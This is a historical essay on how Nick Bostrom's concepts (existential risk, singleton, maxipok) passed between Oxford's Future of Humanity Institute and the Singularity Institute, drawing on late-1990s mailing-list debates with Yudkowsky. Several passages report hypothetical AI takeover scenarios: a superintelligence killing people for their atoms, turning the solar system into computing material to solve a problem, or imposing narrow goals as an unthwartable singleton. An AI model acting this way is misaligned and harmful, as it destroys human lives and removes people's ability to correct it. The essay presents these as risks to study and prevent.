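# Oxford philosophical concepts in the Singularity Institute and the LessWrong community

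## The two institutes and the mailing lists they grew from

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. The Singularity Institute (SI) is an American non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, started with two others in 2000; since 2013 its name has been the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Both did early work on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. Seven ideas that readers associate with Bostrom and with Oxford became working vocabulary at SI and on LessWrong, the community blog on rationality and AI that grew out of an older blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2009:

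- An existential risk is one that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.
- A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.
- Astronomical waste is the value lost while the resources of the reachable universe go unused.
- Anthropic reasoning is inference that allows for observation selection effects, the biases that arise because observers can only ever find themselves in situations that contain observers.
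- An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread of true information.
- Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding protective ones, so that the protective ones come first.
- The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful action to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning agents can take it alone.

"Oxford" is a loose label for these concepts. Bostrom had published some of them before FHI existed, and he and Yudkowsky had been arguing with each other since the 1990s, before either had an institute.

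### Two foundings, 2000 and 2005

Yudkowsky met Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, on the Extropians list, a mailing list for transhumanists (people who want to use technology to radically improve human bodies, minds and lifespans). The two of them and Sabine Atkins, then Sabine Stoeckel, founded SI on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The Atkinses funded it. MIRI says the original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The founders spoke of reaching "the Singularity", the point at which technology produces minds greater than human ones and people can no longer foresee what comes next.

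In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky described SI's long-term purpose as to "directly implement" the Singularity. He also listed what SI was studying, including seed AI (AI designed to understand and rewrite itself) and Friendly AI (his name for an advanced AI designed to have and keep goals that are good for humanity). So SI had some concern for benevolence as well as speed, and over the next few years safety replaced speed as its aim. SI sold its name and web address in December 2012 and became MIRI the following month.

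FHI grew out of a much larger gift that James Martin made to the University of Oxford in 2005. Martin, who had made his fortune in information technology before becoming a futurist, gave more than £70 million, then the largest donation in the university's history. By 2003 Bostrom, a Swede with degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience, had come to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy as a postdoctoral fellow. He heard of Martin's plans and made his case to the university's development office. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Ough (2025) repeats the institute's own legend that the university seated the two men together at a donors' dinner, where Bostrom persuaded Martin. But Bostrom told Ough there was no single turning point, and Martin died in 2013, so the story is second-hand.

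FHI received little funding. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, puts Martin's funding at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist, was one of Bostrom's earliest hires and worked at FHI from January 2006 until it closed. The university initially set up the institute for three years, and FHI counted its publications from November 2005. In its early years it had three salaried researchers besides the director. They spent much of their time on an EU-funded project on the ethics of human enhancement, and Sandberg concedes that some of the research was done to pay the bills. Even so, they had produced 40 journal papers by July 2007.

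FHI's members had discussed the danger of AI for years before it became a core part of the institute's academic research. Sandberg dates this change to around 2010, after Bostrom's chapter on AI outgrew the rest of a planned book on existential risk. The chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that brought in much more funding. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gave £13.3 million in 2018, and FHI had around 40 staff at its peak just before the pandemic.

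In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 it announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames suffocation by bureaucracy. Every former staff member Ough spoke to for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* believed the freezes were meant to stifle their work. But Ough also heard complaints that Bostrom neglected relations with the faculty and that FHI ran up avoidable costs by being uncooperative. The university answered his detailed questions with the general statement it had already issued, so the public learns of the case against FHI mainly through FHI's own former staff. Sandberg warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. He is one of the main sources on the influence of a group to which he belongs.

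Robin Hanson and Carl Shulman also belong to both sides. Hanson, an economist in Virginia, was an Extropian and later a research associate of FHI. Overcoming Bias eventually became his personal blog. Shulman worked as a researcher at SI, was later a research associate at FHI, and wrote papers with Bostrom.

### The Extropians list

The name "Extropian" plays on "entropy", the natural tendency towards decay, which members hoped living things could defy indefinitely. *A Double Feature on the Extropians*, a LessWrong post, describes them as techno-optimist, libertarian transhumanists who were active online in the 1990s, and lists Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler among the prominent members. Some of their discussion was of high quality. A selection of fifteen posts survives from two weeks of debate on the Singularity in September 1998 (Finney, Hanson and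 colleagues, 1998). Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who had popularised the term, took part, as did Yudkowsky, who had just turned nineteen.

In April 1999 Yudkowsky announced a separate list for "Singularitarians", people interested in bringing about the Singularity "as fast as possible". Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, called the Extropians list "the original parent" of the new one and reported complaints that it had too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. He planned to approve members one by one and hoped to attract internet tycoons. The charter excluded philosophy, ethics and the question "whether a future is desirable in principle", with a narrow exception for ethical objections to a specific proposal. Anyone who wanted to discuss the excluded topics could use the Extropians list. A further list, SL4 (for "Shock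 Level Four"), opened in February 2000, five months before SI.

### What Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued about

On 27 March 1999, for example, Bostrom replied to another member, Billy Brown, in a thread with the subject line "Yudkowsky's AI (again)". Brown saw little chance of the Singularity turning out badly for people. He reasoned that if a seed AI could become enormously powerful by itself in a short time, it would soon command physics far beyond nanotechnology, and he could not imagine it caring about something as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom asked why not. He argued that if the AI is better off with our atoms than without them, "however slightly", then everyone could be dead, unless people have been wise enough to make sure that it is ethical. On this argument, an AI without malice could still kill everyone for a small advantage if nothing in its values weighed against doing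 so.

Bostrom had already put the underlying disagreement to Yudkowsky directly on 4 December 1998, writing from the London School of Economics. Yudkowsky's case for haste started from the premise that nobody knows what the objective morality is, so we should create minds intelligent enough to find out. Bostrom denied the premise. He argued that people do know some simple moral truths, for instance that it is wrong to torture the innocent for a little fun. And if it matters, among other things, that people now alive survive into the new era, then the timing of the Singularity becomes a moral question. If postponing it by a year would greatly raise everyone's chance of survival, he thought the right thing would be to wait the year.

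Yudkowsky replied that if survival really mattered morally, superintelligent minds would see this for themselves. Bostrom doubted this, because a sufficiently intelligent being might recognise what is good and still have no motive to act on it. He thought its makers should therefore build in strong moral drives. Yudkowsky (1998), in his message of 6 December, called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that programmers should make the AI seek correct answers rather than give it a particular set, because nobody can work out what a fixed set of values will lead to. An AI with an over-rigid definition of "human", he suggested, might keep people alive for ever, forbid them to change themselves even to relieve their boredom, and leave them screaming. He also held that delay always makes matters worse and that only the amount varies. He compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck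 that no one could stop.

Bostrom answered the next day that people should try to climb into the driver's seat as early as possible because the truck was gathering speed. He proposed a moral system that places great value on human survival, with safeguards such as a clause that would let humans or their descendants democratically overrule its other laws. Yudkowsky had asked what would happen if people got it wrong, and Bostrom replied, "Then possibly we're fucked." He added that he hoped to spend the Christmas holiday writing a paper on controlling a superintelligence.

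Yudkowsky and Bostrom resumed their argument in February 1999, this time about what an artificial mind would be like. On 25 February, Yudkowsky argued that superintelligences would probably have no goal systems. He thought goals were an artefact of human cognitive architecture, and that an AI could make choices by reasoning without any goals to start from. Bostrom thought this was impossible by definition, because intelligent behaviour is purposeful action and a purpose is a goal. He gave the example of a military commander without emotions, who must still know what outcome he wants. By 1 March, Yudkowsky was describing his own fundamental value as "do what is right", which Bostrom called close to vacuous.

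Bostrom's view of the danger in these messages is closer than Yudkowsky's to the position both men later held. Yudkowsky's worry about badly specified values has also held up, although he concluded from it that nobody should try to specify any values.

### Why a shared list hides borrowing

Bostrom's remark about atoms shows how hard it is to tell who took an idea from whom. In a chapter published in 2008, Yudkowsky made the same point in one of his best-known lines, that an AI need not hate people to have another use for their atoms. He could easily have seen Bostrom's version, because he posted in the same thread on 29 March 1999, two days after Bostrom. But Brown had complained, in the passage Bostrom was answering, that he had heard "lots of scary-sounding" stories of this kind, so some version of the fear was probably already circulating on the list. Yudkowsky may have got the idea from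 Bostrom, from someone else, or from his own thinking over the next nine years.

Members of the list read the same posts and drafts, so showing that someone could have met an idea there proves very little. They also worked from common sources. When Bostrom explained on 22 November 1998 what he meant by a singleton, he partly contrasted it with Hanson's paper on a wasteful race to colonise space, which others on the list could also read. Ough adds that Yudkowsky often corresponded with Bostrom, and the public archive does not include anything they wrote to each other privately.

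Luke Muehlhauser posted *AI Risk Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, on LessWrong. One commenter noticed that the circulating copy of the archive included posts from 1996 and 1997, and asked why Muehlhauser had said that posts from before 1998 were supposed to be private. Another doubted that working out who had thought of what first was worth anybody's time.

### Word, argument, decision

Influence can be divided into three grades: adopting a word, relying on the argument behind it, and making a different decision because of it. Each requires its own kind of evidence.

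A dated text is enough to trace a word. On 22 November 1998, Bostrom was still looking for "a really good definition" of a singleton. On 6 December, Yudkowsky used the term in passing in his reply to Bostrom, for what might result if everyone's intelligence rose together. The archive has no clearer example, and this one predates by seven years Bostrom (2005), *What is a Singleton?*, which set out the definition under FHI's name. The text has to be the original, however. The MIRI timeline describes SL4 as a list about existential risks among other things, but that is a later summary, not evidence that anyone used the phrase there in February 2000.

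To show that someone borrowed an argument, we need a passage that credits its source, or at least follows its steps too closely for coincidence. Shared vocabulary is not enough, since Yudkowsky used Bostrom's term "singleton" in the same message in which he rejected Bostrom's proposal for building one's values into a machine. An argument can also be borrowed without its vocabulary. In 1998 Bostrom wanted to give a superintelligence moral drives, and within a few years SI was studying "goal architectures for benevolence" under Yudkowsky's own label, Friendly AI. The similarity between the two programmes is not enough to establish whether Yudkowsky had accepted Bostrom's reasoning or reached the idea independently.

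To show that Bostrom's argument for delay influenced a decision, there must be a change in conduct, and Yudkowsky's conduct did not change at first. He had the argument in front of him in December 1998. Four months later he launched a mailing list for people who wanted the Singularity as fast as possible, and in July 2000 he helped found SI to speed it up. SI later changed its aim, but the order of events is not enough to credit Bostrom with that change. That would require a statement from SI or Yudkowsky, preferably from the time, that Bostrom's reasoning was among the grounds.

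## Existential risk as a category, 2001–2002

Yudkowsky took the phrase "existential risk" from Bostrom, crediting him and giving a date, so it is a good case for distinguishing between adopting a word and adopting an argument or a decision. Bostrom gave a talk on the idea and circulated a paper in the spring of 2001, while he was at Yale. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the paper the following year.

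### The grid and the definition

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom began by describing risks along three dimensions. Scope is the size of the group at risk, intensity is how badly each member would suffer, and probability is the best current subjective estimate that the bad outcome will happen. He set probability aside for the moment and combined three levels of scope with two levels of intensity, which gives six kinds of risk:

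| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |

A terminal outcome either kills its targets or cripples them so badly and irreversibly that they lose most of their chance of living the life they aspire to. A life sentence or severe brain damage is terminal for one person, as permanent enslavement is for a whole people. An existential disaster is terminal for intelligent life from Earth, through either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential.

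Bostrom classed some horrific outcomes as endurable, including a conventional world war and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from them. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would be terminal for the cities it hit but endurable for the species. All-out war between the United States and Russia counts as an existential risk because it might destroy civilisation permanently.

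That last judgement depends on a subjective notion of risk. Before the first atomic explosion, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still called the test the first man-made existential risk, because the people responsible had to act on what they knew at the time.

The category is wider than human extinction, because people could survive for a very long time and still lose nearly everything they might have achieved. It is also narrower in one respect, because the definition concerns intelligent life from Earth rather than *Homo sapiens* in particular. If people gradually turned themselves into another kind of being worth becoming, the species would end without an existential disaster.

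This wording matters for AI in particular, because a machine that killed everyone and then ran the solar system for its own purposes would arguably be intelligent life from Earth itself. Read literally, the first half of the definition might not cover this outcome, but the second half would if the machine's purposes were worth much less than what people and their descendants could have done instead.

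### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, whose names play on T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". The divisions depend on the idea of posthumanity, by which he meant a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than ours.

- In a bang, a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, makes intelligent life extinct. The example that he ranked as most probable was the malicious release of microscopic robots that copy themselves and eat the biosphere.
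- In a crunch, human life goes on but can never develop into posthumanity. Civilisation might collapse, for instance, after it had used up the easily mined coal, oil and metals that the survivors would need to rebuild it.
- In a shriek, people do reach some form of posthumanity, but only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. Someone might copy a human mind onto a computer, and that mind might improve itself so fast that it took control and shaped the world to its own selfish preferences.
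- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses what we value. Beings that spent part of their resources on unproductive "hobbies" might lose out, generation after generation, to beings that spent everything on competing. (The paper's appendix suggests a singleton as a possible way to prevent this.)

Bostrom listed eleven kinds of bang, roughly from most to least probable, as a starting point for discussion. Nuclear war came second and "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth. Asteroids and runaway global warming came last. He thought crunches much less likely than bangs, but he gave shrieks a "substantial" probability.

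The classes sort risks by outcome rather than cause, so AI appears in more than one of them. A superintelligence with badly chosen goals produces a bang if it kills everyone, and a shriek if it imposes those goals on a posthuman world. Bostrom also considered a small group that controls the first superintelligence and successfully picks its goals, which is a shriek if the group's values are narrow enough. On his scheme, a machine that reliably obeys its owners might therefore be unsafe, though someone worried only about extinction could regard it as safe.

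Another consequence of Bostrom's definition is that humanity cannot avoid existential risk by giving up technology. A permanent failure to reach the posthuman stage counts as a crunch, so he concluded that without technology the chance of avoiding existential disaster would be nil. A reader who would be content with a good human life for everyone, for as long as the Earth lasts, has no reason to accept this conclusion.

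### Why people cannot learn from their mistakes

People have learned to manage most dangers, such as epidemics, earthquakes and car accidents, by living through them repeatedly. After an existential disaster, either nobody is left to learn or the survivors can no longer repair the damage. Bostrom concluded that people have to foresee such risks and accept the sacrifices needed to prevent them before anything has gone wrong.

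He gave further reasons to expect neglect. Laws, moral norms and perhaps the human sense of fear developed in response to smaller dangers. Safety from existential risk is also a global public good. Everyone benefits whether or not they pay, so markets and individual countries will tend to supply too little of it. Future generations have the most to lose and cannot contribute. He complained that there was more scholarly work on the habits of the dung fly than on existential risk.

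Bostrom argued that an existential risk could justify using force against a state that had not yet attacked anyone. Suppose one laboratory has built a machine that can assemble almost anything atom by atom, other laboratories are close behind, and a destructive replicator is much easier to make than a defence against one. Most countries might agree to strict controls until the defences are ready. If one country refused and all persuasion failed, he thought the others should use force. They could not wait for proof of the danger, because the proof "might itself be the end".

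The argument against trial and error is strongest for bangs, because in a slow crunch or whimper people might notice things going wrong and have centuries to respond. Bostrom replied that, for whimpers, early decisions may start a process, such as a race to colonise space, that nobody can stop later. He conceded in a footnote that smaller versions of some disasters do provide evidence, as small meteor impacts do for large ones, but he thought most of the serious risks had no such precedent.

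### The 25 per cent estimate and maxipok

Bostrom wrote that in his subjective opinion it would be "misguided" to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He described two ways to reach such a figure. The direct way is to give each possible disaster a probability and subtract their sum from one to get the chance of success. The indirect way is to look for general facts that limit how optimistic anyone can be.

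Bostrom's indirect considerations about existential risk included the fact that we see no sign of extraterrestrial civilisations. Somewhere between a lifeless planet and a civilisation visible across space there must be at least one extremely improbable step. If that step lies behind us, for example in the origin of life, we have been lucky. If it lies ahead, most civilisations like ours destroy themselves or otherwise fail. Bostrom thought that current knowledge of evolution was compatible with the step being behind us. Discovering independently evolved life on another planet would be bad news, because it would make it more likely that the step lies ahead. His other indirect considerations included the doomsday and simulation arguments, and a possible "good-story bias", which leads people to neglect disasters that would make a dull film.

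The figure of 25 per cent does not follow from any of this. Bostrom ranked the disasters but did not add up their probabilities, and he admitted that the evidence on bias was ambiguous. The figure also covers no stated period, which makes it hard to compare with other estimates. Bostrom (2009) later reported that the philosopher John Leslie had put the chance of extinction within five centuries at 30 per cent, and that the astronomer Martin Rees thought the odds of surviving the twenty-first century no better than even. Bostrom's practical conclusions do not depend heavily on the exact figure, since he said that the subject would deserve very serious attention even if the probability were about 1 per cent.

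He derived a rule of thumb, which he called maxipok, from the size of the loss. It says to maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. As a simplified case, suppose all okay outcomes are worth about the same amount, V, and a disaster is worth nothing in comparison. The expected value of an action is then the probability of an okay outcome multiplied by V. Since V is fixed, the best action is the one that makes an okay outcome most likely.

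Maxipok is less reliable where okay outcomes differ greatly, because it treats them all alike. It would rank an action that slightly raised the chance of a barely acceptable future above one that made a wonderful future much more likely. Bostrom himself called it "a kind of satisficing rule", meaning a rule for finding a good enough result, and said that there are clearly other moral goals.

Bostrom also distinguished maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. He argued that some existential risk will always remain. For example, a physical catastrophe that began in a distant galaxy a billion years ago could reach us at any moment. Since the worst case is doom for every action, maximin implies that we should choose whatever is most enjoyable if doom is coming, such as partying.

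### The 2013 restatement

Bostrom had been running FHI for years by the time he returned to the subject at length, and LessWrong was following his work. In December 2011 a LessWrong post, *existential-risk.org by Nick Bostrom* (2011), announced a new website and a working paper called "Existential Risk Prevention as the Most Important Task for Humanity". The poster updated the announcement in response to a comment from Bostrom. The journal *Global Policy* published the paper under a more modest title.

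*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) added the words "premature" and "desirable" to the definition, which now covered premature extinction and the loss of potential for desirable development. "Premature" excludes the case where humanity dies out at the end of the universe after achieving most of what it could, which counts as a success, and "desirable" excludes the loss of potential for a bad future.

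He also enlarged the grid. Scope now ranged from personal and local risks, through global ones, to risks that affect many generations or nearly all future generations. Severity ranged from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. Existential risks are those that would be crushing for nearly all future generations. The new grid included duration in scope, while the old one had counted how many people a disaster would affect and accounted for the future only through the word "terminal".

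The four classes lost their poetic names, and the dividing line changed from posthumanity to "technological maturity", which means close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. The new classes are human extinction (before maturity), permanent stagnation (survival without ever reaching maturity), flawed realization (reaching maturity in a way that irreversibly wastes most of its value) and subsequent ruination (a good start followed by permanent ruin).

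Bostrom's later categories do not match the old ones exactly. Extinction now counts at any speed, whereas a bang had to be relatively sudden. The main whimper of 2002 was the slow erosion of values through competition. Bostrom moved it into flawed realization because the flaw would already be present when humanity reached maturity. Little remained in subsequent ruination except attacks by outsiders such as aliens.

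The most important addition was an explicit calculation of the stakes. Bostrom borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only extinction would also destroy humanity's entire future.

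If a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, that makes 10<sup>18</sup> years of life, or about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a hundred years each. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10<sup>-8</sup>) would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom considered this figure conservative because it leaves out life beyond Earth.

For this calculation, Bostrom explicitly assumed that a life has the same value whenever it occurs, and that creating a new happy person adds value just as saving an existing one does. Many people reject the second assumption, and for them the number is far too large. He replied that other moral views also give reasons to prevent existential disasters, such as a duty to preserve what earlier generations have handed down, though he accepted that these views might give prevention a different priority.

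He reported that estimates of existential risk of 10 to 20 per cent for this century were fairly typical among those who had examined the question. He also explained why very small estimates are untrustworthy. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake. If the catastrophe would have a one in a hundred chance of happening given such a mistake, the real risk is about one in a hundred thousand, nearly all of it from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

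### The objection to "lost potential"

Almost everyone agrees that the death of all human beings would be terrible, but people disagree much more about whether it would be terrible if humanity never colonised space or enhanced itself. One could therefore object that the category makes some outcomes seem as serious as extinction when they are disasters only on a particular, rather transhumanist, view of what the future is for.

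In his 2002 paper, Bostrom admitted that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. He gave an extreme example: if a desirable future must include as many of the people now alive as possible, then a smooth transition to posthumanity that took eighty years would be a major existential risk, because almost everyone alive today would die first. On that view, a long delay for the sake of safety is part of the disaster, though on a more impersonal view it could be the best way to prevent one. He called the underlying problem profound and left it unresolved.

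In the 2013 article, Bostrom conceded that the concept is "in part an evaluative notion". He defined extinction and stagnation by descriptive criteria, but identifying a flawed realization or a ruination requires a value judgement. He denied that this makes the category arbitrary, since some value judgements are hardly controversial. Nearly everyone would call it a dismal failure if a small population lived in misery in a wrecked environment while powerful technology lay unused.

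For harder cases he appealed to moral uncertainty. If we do not know whether an outcome would be bad, but are sure it would not be good, we have reason to avoid it, just as we have reason to stay out of a cave that may contain a lion. This argument works only where nobody seriously thinks the outcome might be good, which is not true of most disputed cases. For example, people disagree about whether it would be good or tragic for human beings to remain roughly as they are.

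Bostrom had a better reply in the idea of option value, the benefit of keeping choices open. If we are confused about what is ultimately valuable, we should try to leave our descendants wiser than we are and able to act on what they learn. Extinction would prevent this, and so would a permanent tyranny or a machine with fixed bad goals. Someone can accept this argument without sharing a particular picture of a good future. The argument gives weaker support to the claim that never reaching technological maturity would be a comparable catastrophe, because powerful technology can also destroy options. Bostrom himself noted that gaining some capabilities too early might doom a civilisation.

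Restricting the term to extinction would avoid the dispute, but it would exclude permanent worldwide slavery and perhaps also a future in which unconscious machines replace people and prosper. Bostrom gives the second outcome as an example of flawed realization. People who worry about AI usually want a term that covers both.

### Who used the phrase first

Yudkowsky's *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001) announced on 18 April that a long draft on Friendly AI was open for comment. Two days later the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation chaired by Eric Drexler, began a gathering in Palo Alto, where Bostrom spoke about existential disasters. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015), a short notice of the talk, gives the gathering's dates as 20 to 22 April and the talk's subtitle as "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong". The title names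 all four classes but does not contain the phrase "existential risk".

The phrase appears in the archive of the Extropians list in a message Yudkowsky sent on 30 April, twelve days before Bostrom announced the paper there. Yudkowsky referred to "planetary risks", explained in brackets that these were "what Nick Bostrom calls 'existential' risks", and then asked, "is that paper out yet, Nick?" He may have heard about the paper from the talk, from a draft or in private.

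Bostrom (2001) announced *Existential Risks* on the list on 12 May as a "presentable version" of his talk. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a notice for Foresight's readers, he claimed the term as his own, writing of "what I call 'existential risks'", and defined them as ways humankind could go extinct or have its potential permanently destroyed. The idea therefore included both extinction and lost potential from the beginning.

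Yudkowsky may have used the phrase earlier, in his draft of 18 April, which predates the talk. The wording of the draft is unknown. Its table of contents does not contain the phrase, but it does list a chapter on policy, where the later version uses it. A use in the draft would move the date back by twelve days, but it would hardly make Yudkowsky the inventor, since he named Bostrom as the source on 30 April.

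The finished version of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), dated 15 June 2001, calls AI an existential risk in Bostrom's sense, quotes Bostrom's definition and notes that badly programmed superintelligence is fourth on Bostrom's list of eleven "bangs". However, the surviving copy was typeset later by MIRI and cites Bostrom's paper as a work of 2002, so somebody changed at least the reference after June 2001. The rest of the passage may also have changed, which makes it less useful as evidence than it looks.

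### What Bostrom took from SI

Ideas also passed in the other direction. Bostrom thanked Brian Atkins of SI for comments on the paper, and he cited Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI 0.9" twice. Yudkowsky replaced the 0.9 drafts with version 1.0 in June 2001, so Bostrom probably added the citation in the eight weeks between the two versions.

Bostrom cited it for "further analysis" of badly programmed superintelligence, and his account closely resembles Yudkowsky's. He warned that programmers might raise a subgoal to a supergoal, turning a means into an end. His example was a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and converts the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Yudkowsky's April draft already listed a failure called "subgoal stomp" in its contents. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky discussed an AI that converts the solar system into computing material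 to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics.

Yudkowsky presented the Riemann example as something a sceptic might raise, which suggests that it was already familiar and that he may not have invented it. But the shared terms and the citation at exactly this point are good evidence that Bostrom relied on SI's work for at least part of his account of AI. SI took the term "existential risk" from Bostrom.

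Atkins was still recommending Bostrom's paper on 25 February 2002. In a discussion of the "top 10 ways the world will end", he called it "one of the more definitive works in this area" and sent readers to Bostrom's website. He signed the message with SI's name. Oxford's record dates the paper's publication to 1 March 2002, so Atkins, SI's co-founder, was promoting it before then.

### How SI used the idea

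In the message of 30 April 2001, Yudkowsky was arguing against the caution of Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, who had written that he opposed building powerful AI as long as there was a non-negligible chance of catastrophe. Yudkowsky answered that nobody can eliminate existential risk entirely, so the aim must be to minimise it. He argued that people who cannot tolerate any such risk will prefer a plan with a 1 per cent chance of complete safety and a 99 per cent chance of a 60 per cent risk to one with a definite 20 per cent risk. The total risk in the first plan is about 59 per cent (0.99 × 60), nearly three times as high.

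Yudkowsky was arguing against Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had called in *Wired* for relinquishing the most dangerous technologies. He thought that trying to ban them would probably drive the research into secret projects run by irresponsible groups. *Creating Friendly AI* repeats the comparison with more extreme numbers, comparing a 95 per cent chance of a 90 per cent risk with the certainty of a 20 per cent risk.

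The arithmetic is correct, but the percentages were invented for illustration and do not address Leitl's position. Leitl had explicitly dismissed relinquishment and asked people to "just hold the horses until we're ready", which is close to Bostrom's 1998 case for delay. The relevant comparison was between building AI soon and building it later with better preparation. Yudkowsky simply asserted that he had explained in detail why slowing down increases the risk, and demanded an equally detailed case from the other side.

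Minimising the total probability of disaster is the same rule as maxipok, but Yudkowsky may have reached it independently. He wrote before the paper appeared on the list, nobody knows whether Bostrom's talk included the rule, and anyone who accepts that some risk is unavoidable could arrive at it without help. The archive does show that he took the word from Bostrom.

SI kept the same policy after it adopted the vocabulary of existential risk. Yudkowsky concluded his comparison of technologies in *Creating Friendly AI* by advising that Friendly AI be developed shortly after computers become powerful enough for it, and he argued against slowing down. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes SI's original mission as building safe advanced AI for the enormous good it could do. This description makes the early institute sound more cautious than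 MIRI's own account does, but in both accounts SI's purpose was to build AI.

By 2010 SI's stated purpose had become preventing a disaster. Yudkowsky and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Reducing long-term catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence* that SI "aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion", the rapid process in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. One would expect this aim from an organisation that had accepted Bostrom's priorities, but Yudkowsky had adopted the phrase "existential risk" nine years earlier, and for at least the first of those years he used it to argue for speed.

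## The singleton, or one agency in control of the world

Bostrom first published the idea of a singleton in the appendix to his 2002 paper, as a possible way to prevent a "whimper" in which competition slowly erodes what people value.

### The evolutionary argument

The appendix sets out the argument in eleven steps. Bostrom began by warning that evolution does not always produce more complex or more valuable beings. It produced people on Earth, but only a planet where evolution produced observers could have anyone to notice, so our history is weak evidence that evolution tends to do this. Human evolution seems to have stopped only because human generations are long. Machine minds, and human minds copied onto computers, could reproduce almost instantly given enough resources. They could also redesign themselves in advance instead of waiting for competitors to replace them. Their evolution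 might therefore be very fast.

Competition would then favour the most productive minds over the hobbyists. Bostrom argued that evolution gave people a love of play presumably because play was useful to our ancestors, and that nothing guarantees we will care about the useful activities of the future, which may not even involve consciousness.

How much the hobbyists lose depends on how secure property rights are. If nobody can take their resources, they become poorer only relative to others. Suppose two populations start out equally rich. One invests everything and doubles its resources every generation, while the other spends a little on music and grows its resources by 90 per cent. After a hundred generations, the second population is far richer than at the start but owns only about 0.6 per cent of the total. Bostrom thought that whether this was an existential disaster depended on how much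 potential was lost. If property rights are weak, the more efficient population can take everything, and the hobbyists die out. He doubted that anyone could enforce property rights almost perfectly over cosmic distances.

A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else to subsidise them. But a neighbouring society without such subsidies would eventually outcompete it, so the policy works only if every society adopts it. Bostrom concluded that this may require a singleton.

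Bostrom described the argument as a "suggestive narrative" rather than a proof. The disaster follows only if no singleton forms and competition does not happen to reward the things we value. The argument also requires the singleton to last, though Bostrom did not say so. If it collapsed after a thousand years, the competition would start again.

### The definition and its history

Bostrom expanded these remarks in *What is a Singleton?*, a short note he wrote at FHI in 2005 and published in a journal in 2006. He wrote that the single agency at the top could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It would also effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not qualify as a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

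A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom also included cases with no government. For example, all advanced cultures might come to share the same basic values, or a moral code might include a rule that its followers favour one another, giving everyone else an incentive to join. He counted the shared values, together with the people who hold them, as an "agency" in a broad sense.

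All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems. Besides harmful evolution, Bostrom's examples included arms races, a wasteful race to colonise space, and extreme inequality after one group gains a decisive technological lead. The winning group might itself become a singleton, but he thought one created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He cited the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to states and international institutions, and technologies such as surveillance and reliable lie detection, though he noted that cryptography might work against centralised control. The trend is weak evidence, since empires have also broken up and the number of independent states grew greatly during the twentieth century. His broad definition also makes the prediction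 easier to fulfil and less informative, because a peaceful agreement on values and a permanent dictatorship would both confirm it.

The idea was at least seven years older than the note. On 8 September 1998, Bostrom told the Extropians list that he had defined a singleton as a power that faces no external competition and is constrained only by nature and its own standards. His "singleton thesis" was then that a permanent singleton would form in the "non-distant future". By 2005 he claimed only that one would form eventually and might be permanent.

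### Yudkowsky's Sysop

In September 1998, Bostrom replied to Yudkowsky, who had referred to Bostrom's "noncompetitive ecology". Bostrom presumed that Yudkowsky meant the singleton thesis, and pointed out that a singleton could choose to have fierce competition inside it. So Yudkowsky very probably knew of the idea by then. Two years later he was defending his own version of a world under one authority, which he called the Sysop.

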